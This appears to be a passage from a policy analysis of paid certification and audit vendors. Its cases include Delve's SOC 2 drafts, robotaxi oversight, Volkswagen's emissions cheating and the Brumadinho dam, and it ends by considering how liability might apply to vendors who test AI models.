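No researchers appear to have repeated a random sample of SOC 2 audits, the way engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Pawlicki agreed with her interviewer that most SOC reports are done properly, but she gave no figures, and the AICPA has an interest in defending the reports. She also described software companies that allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports for accountants who had done no work.

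### Delve: the allegations and the reply

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits. In 2025 it raised $32 million in a round led by Insight Partners, which praised it in the announcement for helping companies "get certified faster". That December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, claiming that it had left a spreadsheet of draft audit reports open to the public and was writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted the leak but denied the rest.

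In March 2026 DeepDelver, who says several clients worked on the investigation, published an analysis of the drafts. The drafts included 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. The count comes from searching for particular sentences, so it doesn't by itself show that the rest of each report matched, though later accounts often call the 493 reports nearly identical.

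In the auditors' sections, all 259 Type II drafts stated that no security incidents had occurred during the period, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. All 259 also stated that the client had lost no customers and had made no significant changes to key staff. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in those months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be less than one in 500,000.

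DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained test results and a favourable opinion, even though the client had not yet described its company or supplied a diagram of its system. Some rows of the spreadsheet held only random keystrokes, and these had also produced finished-looking reports.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company never issues reports. It says that Delve gives clients a draft, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. It describes overlap as normal because most clients adopt a standard set of controls. It also says that auditors supply the report templates and that Delve's ready-made board minutes are starting points for clients to edit.

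Standard controls could explain why hundreds of clients shared the same descriptions, but not why a draft would contain the results of tests that nobody had yet run, unless the auditor later replaced that text. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the final reports differ from the drafts. DeepDelver compared several final reports with their drafts and says that only the auditor's digital signature was new. A few examples can't establish what happened to hundreds of clients, and the allegations remain unproven.

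The price is another reason for doubt. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, but when the client mentioned a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the audits had cost nothing, $6,000 would have left $30 an hour for the testers. According to DeepDelver, the client received only an automated scan.

### What happened next

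In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve dropped some audit firms, stopped all automation involving the auditors' work and offered free repeat audits. Kaushik still called many of the claims fabricated. He said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the data for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the drafts are genuine.

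Y Combinator, an early investor in Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Infinity Compliance's timeline dates the two companies' split to April 4. No government agency appears to have announced action against Delve or its auditors. At least one private lawsuit over a data breach names Delve as a defendant because it helped certify a supplier involved in the breach, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle.

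The accounting profession changed its instructions to peer reviewers. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. It warns that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a boilerplate report may look reasonable until it is compared with another. It suggests that reviewers who see signs of trouble compare several engagements, often about five. From June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early to offer help.

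The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on a SOC 2 engagement as a risk factor. Hours are a direct, if crude, measure of how hard an auditor looked for problems. A firm can pad its timesheets, but it can't easily explain how a few accountants completed hundreds of audits in a few months.

These checks might have caught what DeepDelver describes, though ordinary peer review may not have. DeepDelver accuses the auditor of Scape, one of Delve's customers, of signing Delve's drafts. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* says that this auditor had been through AICPA peer review.

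### Fraud and ordinary leniency

An accountant who signs a report on tests that nobody ran commits fraud, but a lenient auditor can run every test and still find little. The auditor might check five employees' laptops instead of 25, accept a screenshot the client took, or agree that a missed access review was an isolated slip. Each choice could be reasonable professional judgement. Comparing reports will expose copied tests, but it won't reveal that an auditor consistently chose the easier option.

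DeepDelver's account includes a milder case of this kind. A more established audit firm reviewed one of Delve's best-known clients and appears to have written its own tests and conclusions. But the audit report's description of the system mentioned protections the firm had not tested. A customer who read the description and the clean opinion might have assumed the opinion covered everything described.

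Software companies that send clients to auditors also change the auditor's incentives. DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by cheating for one of them. That protection weakens if one software company supplies most of the clients. An auditor that fails too many clients could lose all its referrals at once, so the future business that depends on pleasing the software company ($V$ in the incentive condition) is far larger than any single client's fee. DeepDelver alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. Delve says clients can choose their own auditor. The AICPA's ethics staff now warn accountants about contracts with software companies that create financial dependence or limit their access to evidence.

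### What certificates achieve

The demand for certificates does make some companies do basic security work. Even DeepDelver, who calls the process fake, describes each employee spending about two hours on training, a background check and securing a laptop. When stricter customers asked for evidence, the company tried to do the rest properly, and later had help from an outside security adviser that Delve provided. A start-up with no security staff might not have done any of this unless a sale depended on it.

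Much of the benefit may also come before the audit, when clients fix problems such as old user accounts that were never closed. As with clean audit opinions on financial statements, a high pass rate may partly reflect such repairs. Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified companies wouldn't settle how much certification helps, because companies that seek certificates may hold more valuable data or already take security more seriously.

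Accreditation can remove bad vendors if someone looks closely enough at their work. In the AICPA's "enhanced oversight" programme, a specialist re-examines an engagement that a peer reviewer has already judged. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the programme has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but the journal gives no figures. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an accountant's commentary on the affair, Oliver asks whether anyone was monitoring how many reports each firm signed and how similar they were. The new guidance tells reviewers to check for similarity, but this check will reach only firms that come up for review.

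## Autonomous vehicles: who tests them, who pays and what is examined

A vendor reviewing a driverless-car company may confirm that the company follows good procedures without judging whether its cars drive safely enough. People may mistake such a review for proof of safety, just as a customer may take a SOC 2 report as proof that a service is secure, although the auditor checked only the controls that the company had listed. How much anyone else checks depends on the country.

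### Approval before the sale or checks afterwards

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency has to approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later test the car, investigate it and order a recall. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software drives. Disputes can therefore start after the cars are on the road. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) describes an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi already deployed in Austin.

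A company whose vehicle breaks an equipment rule can ask NHTSA for an exemption, and NHTSA can set conditions on it. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received one in July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles over two years, under closer oversight than usual, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

NHTSA now wants to test the driving as well. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to define the "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, a draft of which would require companies to submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee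 advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026.

A bill on driverless trucks has had much broader support, passing a House committee by 62 votes to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the maker would have to show, in a documented safety case, that its truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Despite the title, the full House had not passed the bill when they wrote.

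California does require permission in advance. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where a company's driverless cars may run, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, won the department's approval for San Diego, Sacramento and other areas in November 2025. It then asked the commission, in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), to approve a new passenger safety plan. The letter was public, and anyone could protest against it. The department's first draft rules, in December 2015, would also have required a driving test by an outside organisation, but the state dropped the test before driverless deployment became legal in 2018.

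A carmaker seeking type approval in the European Union can apply to the authority of any member country, and the approval is valid in all of them. The carmaker also picks and pays the technical service, a firm such as TÜV SÜD or DEKRA, that runs or witnesses the tests. It can therefore shop around for both the authority and the technical service, as software makers can among Common Criteria laboratories.

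The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require an audit of how the maker manages safety and a review of its safety argument, as well as the usual track and road tests. They originally capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. UN countries have drafted a similar regulation for use well beyond Europe and planned to vote on it in June 2026. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

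Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise self-driving vehicles, which must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A named company will be responsible for how each vehicle drives, and it will commit a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. This approach puts liability on the client. In Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston's certification model, that is better than raising the certifier's liability.

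### How Volkswagen's diesels passed their tests

The diesel emissions scandal is the best-known failure of vehicle approval. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test, partly from the steering wheel staying still. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

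None of the organisations that approved the cars discovered the cheating. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean, which would have helped it argue for tougher rules in Europe. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

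The ICCT published the results of the road tests, which had cost well under $100,000, in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but Californian officials retested them and found that the problem remained. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the following year. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

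An honest laboratory would have passed these cars too, so the failure can't be blamed simply on the technical services that carmakers paid. The software worked only because everyone ran the same test, and even a careful tester had almost no chance of finding it that way. Approval also failed in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency, unlike NHTSA, certifies cars before sale, but it relied mainly on the makers' own test data.

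The client-pays model probably did more harm by letting carmakers exploit the test's tolerances. European carmakers prepared the test cars themselves and could choose among technical services, so these services had little reason to object if a client used every allowance in the rules. The ICCT estimated that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Nobody has shown how much of the increase in that gap came from lenient vendors, since the rules were also generous.

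Nobody was paid to look beyond the required test, either. The European Commission's scientists had reported by 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but no authority looked for illegal software. After the scandal, Germany's approval authority examined 53 models, and carmakers agreed to recall about 630,000 cars. Officials learned from these tests, as they did from the roadside checks on California's garages, because the businesses being checked had not arranged them.

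The EU added a road test in 2017 and rewrote its approval law in 2018. Authorities now audit technical services more strictly. Each country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered, or about 250 a year across the EU. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle. It had also proposed ending direct payments from carmakers to technical services, but governments and the European Parliament kept the payments.

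NHTSA's planned driving tests could be too predictable, a weakness Volkswagen exploited in emissions tests. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the agency wants tests that are objective and repeatable, and Claims Journal quotes NHTSA's chief as saying that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. A company that knows all the test scenarios can train its software on them. Even if nobody meant to cheat, the car might then pass the tests but fail to handle similar situations elsewhere.

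### Crash testers that carmakers do not hire

American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which buys most of the cars it tests from dealers and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested this way, two were rated "good" and one "acceptable". The other eight, including models from Mercedes, BMW, Audi and Lexus, received lower ratings, though all 11 cars were legal to sell.

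Carmakers strengthened their cars, but often only where the institute had tested them. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then added the passenger-side crash to its ratings. A technical service could not have done this, because the law fixes its tests and the carmaker pays only for those.

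Insurers pay claims when people are hurt, so they gain if the institute finds dangerous cars. The institute's older frontal test also seems to reflect how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. The institute calculates that drivers of cars rated good in that test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Euro NCAP, Europe's equivalent, has governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups as members. In its first results, in 1997, it gave the Rover 100 one star, and Rover stopped making the car within a year. Carmakers protested that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four a few months later. In 2017 Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto zero stars.

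Euro NCAP is a useful comparison with technical services because carmakers pay for many of its tests. Euro NCAP writes the test, selects the individual car and publishes the rating, so paying for a test doesn't let a carmaker make it easier or hide a bad result. Control over those decisions may matter more than the source of the money. Carmakers also can't switch to a rival that European buyers know equally well.

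Both bodies test systems that help a human driver. In 2024 the institute rated how well 14 such systems kept drivers attentive, and 11 did poorly. Robotaxis are much harder for them to test because nobody can buy a Waymo from a dealer and the company can change the software overnight.

### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

Robotaxi companies decide which outsiders see their internal records. Waymo has hired TÜV SÜD for three reviews. TÜV SÜD is facing claims over a Brazilian dam that collapsed after its subsidiary had certified it as stable.

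| Programme | Announced | What TÜV SÜD did | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with police, fire and ambulance crews | December 2024 | Reviewed the programme and took part in closed-course tests | Industry guideline |
| Writing and managing the safety case | November 2025 | Read policies, interviewed staff and checked that they followed the policies | Industry guideline and ISO 15026-2 |
| Remote assistance | November 2025 | Reviewed training and practice, and watched staff work for several days | Industry guideline |

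Remote assistants are people who give a car extra information when it meets something confusing. Waymo announced that both 2025 audits had confirmed that its programmes followed the standards. The announcement gives no fee, number of hours or list of recommendations, so an outsider can't tell how hard the auditors looked. CleanTechnica (2025) covered the audits by quoting the company at length.

The safety-case audit covered how Waymo builds its argument. ISO 15026-2 sets requirements for the structure and contents of such an argument, but not for the quality of the contents. An auditor can therefore find that every claim has evidence attached without deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to justify putting a car on the road. Waymo staff made a similar distinction in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which explains the company's method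 but does not include the safety case itself. They wrote that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system).

The industry guidelines come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group linked to the engineering body SAE. In the first-responder announcement, Waymo quotes its head of safety best practices, Francesca Favarò, as saying that the company "has spent years informing industry best practices". Few outsiders know as much about running robotaxis, so Waymo's advice was probably useful. But if the guidelines reflect Waymo's own practices, the company is likely to do well when assessed against them.

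The first-responder review examined the cars' behaviour more closely than the others did. TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that a Waymo could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an accident scene. The tests covered only a few situations, and Waymo knew that testers were watching.

A later blackout showed how much these reviews left out. On December 20, 2025, weeks after the remote-assistance audit, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo told the state that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they can go. Waymo said a surge of these requests caused a backlog, which delayed some cars and added to the congestion. A company could follow a guideline on what remote assistants should do and still have too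 few of them for a blackout.

Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that it faced scrutiny because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. That July, federal officials told the whole industry that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Passengers should therefore not read the audits as a judgment of how well the cars drive, although none of this proves that TÜV SÜD overlooked something it had agreed to examine.

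Crash records are more direct evidence of how the cars drive. In its letter to the California commission, Waymo says its cars have had fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers would be expected to have. The company made that comparison itself, and TÜV SÜD's audits are not evidence for or against it.

### The case for auditing procedures, and Koopman's objections

There are good reasons to audit how a company works. A sound process for deciding when to release software applies to every version, while a track test covers only one, which may be out of date within weeks. Outside testers also have far less time than the company, which can run huge numbers of simulations, so their few weeks may be better spent checking whether the company searches for failures honestly and thoroughly.

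Favarò and colleagues describe a form on which the people writing Waymo's safety case must record the limits of each argument and the alternatives they rejected. Other staff review the result, including one person whose job is to guard against bias, but all of them work for Waymo. An outside auditor can check whether these steps happen.

Preparing for an audit can also make a company write down its informal habits and fix the gaps it finds, as some SOC 2 clients do. There seem to be no public before-and-after figures showing how much driverless-car companies improve this way.

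UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, is a stricter model for outside review. It lists the subjects a safety case must cover but sets no pass mark for driving. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman described himself to Congress as the standard's primary author and a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years.

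In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman argues that nobody should be expected to work routinely against their own incentives. He calls a review independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. By that definition, a vendor that expects to lose next year's contract over an adverse finding isn't independent, even if it is a separate company.

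UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claims to expertise. They can't have helped develop the product, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. This seems to allow a company to use its own employees as assessors. For life-critical systems, though, an outside body must accredit the assessor's independence. Accreditation can rule out a vendor with an obvious conflict, but if the client chooses among accredited vendors, it can choose a lenient one.

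Koopman also asks what a company does with a negative assessment. It could treat the assessment as a veto, a list of repairs or advice to ignore, and it could avoid putting anything in writing. He suggests that companies make a positive assessment a condition of release, so that managers under deadline pressure must work towards passing. This improves incentives only if the assessor is hard to please. Otherwise, it makes a pass more valuable to the client and increases the pressure on the vendor to grant one.

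The Center for Auto Safety (2025), a consumer group, advises regulators to ask whether a company's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. Waymo could cite TÜV SÜD's work, but a regulator would still have to ask whether the auditors had judged the safety case or the procedures for writing it.

### The assessor rules that NHTSA withdrew

NHTSA came close to setting rules for these vendors. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept closer oversight, in some cases in return for exemptions from vehicle standards. Applicants would have had to submit an independent assessment of their safety case, safety management and conformity with industry standards.

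NHTSA (2025) planned to reject an assessment if the vendor's fee depended on the result, if the vendor had a financial interest in the applicant, or if someone who stood to gain from approval owned or controlled the vendor. Vendors would have had to disclose any role in developing the product. The vendor's report would have listed what it examined, every concern and recommendation, and any documents or data the applicant refused to provide. The applicant would then have explained what it had done about each recommendation.

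The applicant would also have had to disclose any other assessments it had started, including those it had cut short. NHTSA wanted to know whether a company had replaced a vendor to avoid a bad report. Such a rule weakens the client's main threat, which is to replace a strict vendor, because doing so would attract the regulator's attention. But the three grounds for rejection did not include the hope of repeat business, so a lenient vendor could still have expected more work.

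The agency withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. Carmakers had complained that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits, and some commenters had objected to the independent assessor. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted the programme to be compulsory. A voluntary scheme has to attract the companies it examines, which makes it hard to include the disclosures that would be most useful to everyone else.

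### Cruise pays for a damning report

Clients sometimes pay for reports that embarrass them. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early accounts to officials and the press left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

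Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. The lawyers examined more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. Cruise published the findings in January 2024.

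By then, most of the usual reasons to prefer a clean report had gone. Regulators already had the video, Cruise had lost its permits, and its chief executive had resigned. Few people would have believed a favourable report, and a harsh one could help General Motors show that the company was changing. The vendors had little to fear from criticising managers who had already left.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers were gentler on the question that carried the most legal risk. They concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff had intended to mislead regulators, and they blamed much of the failure on a poor internet connection while staff played the video. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The difference does not prove that the firm was lenient with its client,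 because the prosecutors may have had evidence that the lawyers lacked.

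## What a vendor loses when it misses a failure

Cruise's investigators could write a harsh report because the crash was already public. A vendor that tests a product before anything has gone wrong must weigh next year's contract against the expected loss from missing a failure, $qL$, where $q$ is the chance that someone traces the miss to the vendor and $L$ is the loss that follows. When a client wants a pass and pays a fixed fee, $qL$ is the vendor's only financial reason to search longer than the contract requires.

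The client can sue the vendor for breach of contract, and people harmed by the product can sue it for negligence. An authority can withdraw the vendor's licence, other clients can leave, and prosecutors can charge the staff who signed the report.

### Contract terms that shrink the loss

Testing contracts commonly cap what the client can recover, often at the fee for the job or a small multiple of it. Courts may refuse to apply a cap to fraud, and in some countries to gross negligence, so the cap mainly protects vendors against claims of ordinary negligence.

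In the invented example, an exposed miss cost the vendor $2 million. Suppose $1.5 million of this was damages to the client and the rest was lost business. If the contract capped damages at a fee of $40,000, the loss would fall to $540,000. At a 10% chance of exposure, a finding that was worth $80,000 to the vendor would instead cost it $66,000, so the vendor would do only the minimum. The chance of exposure would have to exceed one in three before the vendor searched voluntarily.

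A no-reliance clause states that the report is for the client's use only and that the vendor owes nothing to other readers. Accounting firms often make outsiders sign a letter accepting this before letting them see a report.

Courts had already limited such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an auditor's certificate for a company that was insolvent. New York's highest court ruled that the lender could sue for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because one careless slip could otherwise make an auditor liable to "an indeterminate class" of people. Courts are often more willing to allow claims when someone is physically hurt. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash.

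Vendors also limit a conclusion to the version they tested and the date they tested it. The limits are usually accurate, but they also give the vendor a defence if the product fails later. A TÜV SÜD subsidiary certified a Brazilian dam that later collapsed. TÜV SÜD (2019) stated that the subsidiary's declaration described the dam's condition "at the time it was sent to Vale", the mine's owner.

### The dam at Brumadinho

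The dam held back waste from an iron-ore mine near the town of Brumadinho. It collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 272 people, about four months after TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had declared it stable.

BBC's *Brazil dam* describes internal emails that investigators seized. TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, including one to study liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to flow like a liquid. In May 2018 an employee wrote that the study was nearly finished but "everything points that it won't pass". According to the investigators, staff worked around the problem by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as no explosions around the site, a condition the BBC considered unlikely to be met in mining country. An email that November, after the certificate was issued, still acknowledged a liquefaction problem.

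Two other firms had refused to certify the dam and lost the work. Brazilian prosecutors say that Vale regularly took contracts away from certifiers whose results it disliked, according to the *Q&A* by ECCHR, a human-rights group that supports the victims. Prosecutors also allege that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm for knowingly disguising*. *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* quotes Vale's reply that the finger Namba pointed "in fact points to no one but himself".

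Vale asked the court for TÜV SÜD's audit documents, arguing that the firm could be responsible if it had not fulfilled its contract. A vendor may therefore end up in a dispute with a client even after giving the client the answer it wanted.

The legal proceedings are unfinished almost eight years later:

- **Damages.** About 1,500 survivors and relatives are claiming roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD in Munich. KNA (2026), in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, reports that the court is considering whether the German parent company is responsible for events in Brazil. The technical reports it had commissioned had not arrived by late November. The court scheduled hearings for December 2, 3 and 10, and Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, reports that it would hear the engineers who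 certified the dam.
- **Brazilian prosecution.** Hearings began in February 2026 against Vale, TÜV SÜD's subsidiary and 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The main charge against the individuals is homicide, on the basis that they knowingly accepted the risk of deaths. In June the Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused to end the case against four defendants, according to Carneiro (2026), in *Tragédia de Brumadinho*. Three of the four are TÜV SÜD engineers, as Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*, explains.
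- **German investigation.** Munich prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time limit expires in January 2029 and that they have yet to charge anyone. They expect to finish by early 2027, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, which adds that the company denies the allegations.

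The Brazilian defendants have already lost their engineering licences, according to ECCHR.

If the company had been certain to pay the full €600 million once its mistake came to light, even a 0.7% chance of discovery would have outweighed €4 million of contracts. Refusing to sign therefore seems to have been the better financial choice for the company as a whole. But the local office stood to lose the contracts at once, while any large claim might fall on the parent company many years later. It is still unclear how far up the company the decision went, though some emails show that local staff meant to inform at least one manager in Germany.

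The dam disaster has not stopped TÜV SÜD from growing. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, gives revenue of €3.6 billion in 2025, up 36% from 2021. Waymo's reviews all came after the collapse. A committee of TÜV SÜD's supervisory board met five times in 2025 about the dam. Revenue might have grown faster without the scandal, but a company that also inspects lifts and cars can lose its standing with mining companies and keep most of its business.

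### Patients against the certifier of PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when about 300,000 women had the implants. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

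A German patient sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine business records, though it had to act on evidence of a problem. The ruling left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim, but in 2020 the German court accepted that patients could in principle hold a certifier liable.

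French courts have been harder on TÜV Rheinland, though not consistently. In 2017 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women, or €3,000 each, as an interim payment. Appeal courts disagreed about whether it was at fault, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found it negligent. Further appeals followed. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

Paying 300,000 women €3,000 each would cost €900 million, but few people who rely on a certificate have the time or money to sue a foreign certifier for a decade. TÜV Rheinland kept its place in the market and reported revenue of €2.98 billion, up 9.7% in a year, in its *2025 Annual Results* (2026).

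The ruling on unannounced visits shows how much a vendor's liability depends on the duties the rules set for it. A vendor can skip a check the rules don't require and still have a good defence. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

### Suits against Trustwave

Trustwave, a payment-card assessor, had passed Heartland before the company disclosed its breach. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million after the breach and sued Trustwave in 2018 to recover the money. They alleged that Trustwave had missed signs of the attack and wrongly certified Heartland. Trustwave asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed the insurers nothing.

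Two banks sued Trustwave in 2014 after thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, but they withdrew their claims within weeks. Trustwave's chief executive denied the banks' allegation that the company had monitored Target's network. Outsiders who can't see the contract may not know what a vendor agreed to do, or whether it did the work badly.

The casino company Affinity Gaming also sued Trustwave, which it had hired to investigate a breach in 2013. Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach, but Affinity alleged that another security firm later found intruders still active. Affinity could compare the two firms' findings because it had paid for a second investigation.

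There seems to be no public judgment finding Trustwave at fault in any of these cases. In 2015, a year after the banks sued, the telecoms company Singtel agreed to buy almost all of Trustwave for about $810 million.

### The end of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When Enron's accounts came under investigation in 2001, Andersen's staff shredded documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

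Andersen had kept most of its clients after earlier, expensive audit failures. In 2001 it agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of the appliance maker Sunbeam and a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management. It collapsed after it was criminally charged with destroying evidence, so its case is a much better warning against concealment than against careless auditing.

Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell by about 2% after the firm admitted the shredding, possibly because the damage to its reputation made investors trust those clients' accounts less. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree later attributed much of the fall to other news on the same days.

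Enron's investors recovered more than $7 billion, mostly from banks, and Andersen's American firm contributed $72.5 million. A vendor can't pay more than it has, so if a $50 million claim would bankrupt a small firm, it has little more to fear from a $1 billion claim.

Governments may also hesitate to destroy a vendor when few are left. In 2005 the auditor KPMG admitted wrongdoing over tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction that might have reduced the number of large audit firms from four to three.

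### How often anyone traces a miss

These cases can't supply a figure for $q$, because they exclude misses that nobody traced to a vendor. The Brumadinho collapse provides rare evidence of such misses. Seven weeks after it, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". Without the disaster, perhaps nobody would have re-examined those calculations. The BBC reported that two days after the collapse, an employee reassured his boss about three other dams the firm had certified. He said the mudslide had affected them all, apparently meaning that nobody could now check the work.

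Even so, a dam failure is fairly easy to trace to the people who certified the dam, because the dam stays in one place, fails on a known date, and has a certificate signed by named engineers. A developer may retrain an AI model, or give it new instructions or a new safety filter, after the test, and the vendor can then say it never saw the version that failed. The harm may also consist of thousands of bad answers to different people who don't know about each other and who each lose too little to hire a lawyer.

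To hold a vendor to account for such a failure, someone has to notice it, link it to the version the vendor tested, show that it fell within the scope, and show that a careful tester would have found it. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, $q$ is about 6%, below the 9% at which the vendor in the invented example began to search voluntarily.

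A missed failure can be easier to investigate in software than in a collapsed dam, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the vendor tested, along with the vendor's prompts and the model's answers. Investigators could then rerun the failure on that copy, if the contract required the parties to keep these records and let someone else see them.

### When the threat is too large

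Raising the penalty can make a vendor refuse the work. In July 2010, the Dodd–Frank Act made it easier to hold credit-rating agencies liable for ratings that appeared in bond prospectuses. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, and sales of new asset-backed securities stalled because the law required ratings in the prospectuses for some bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement within days.

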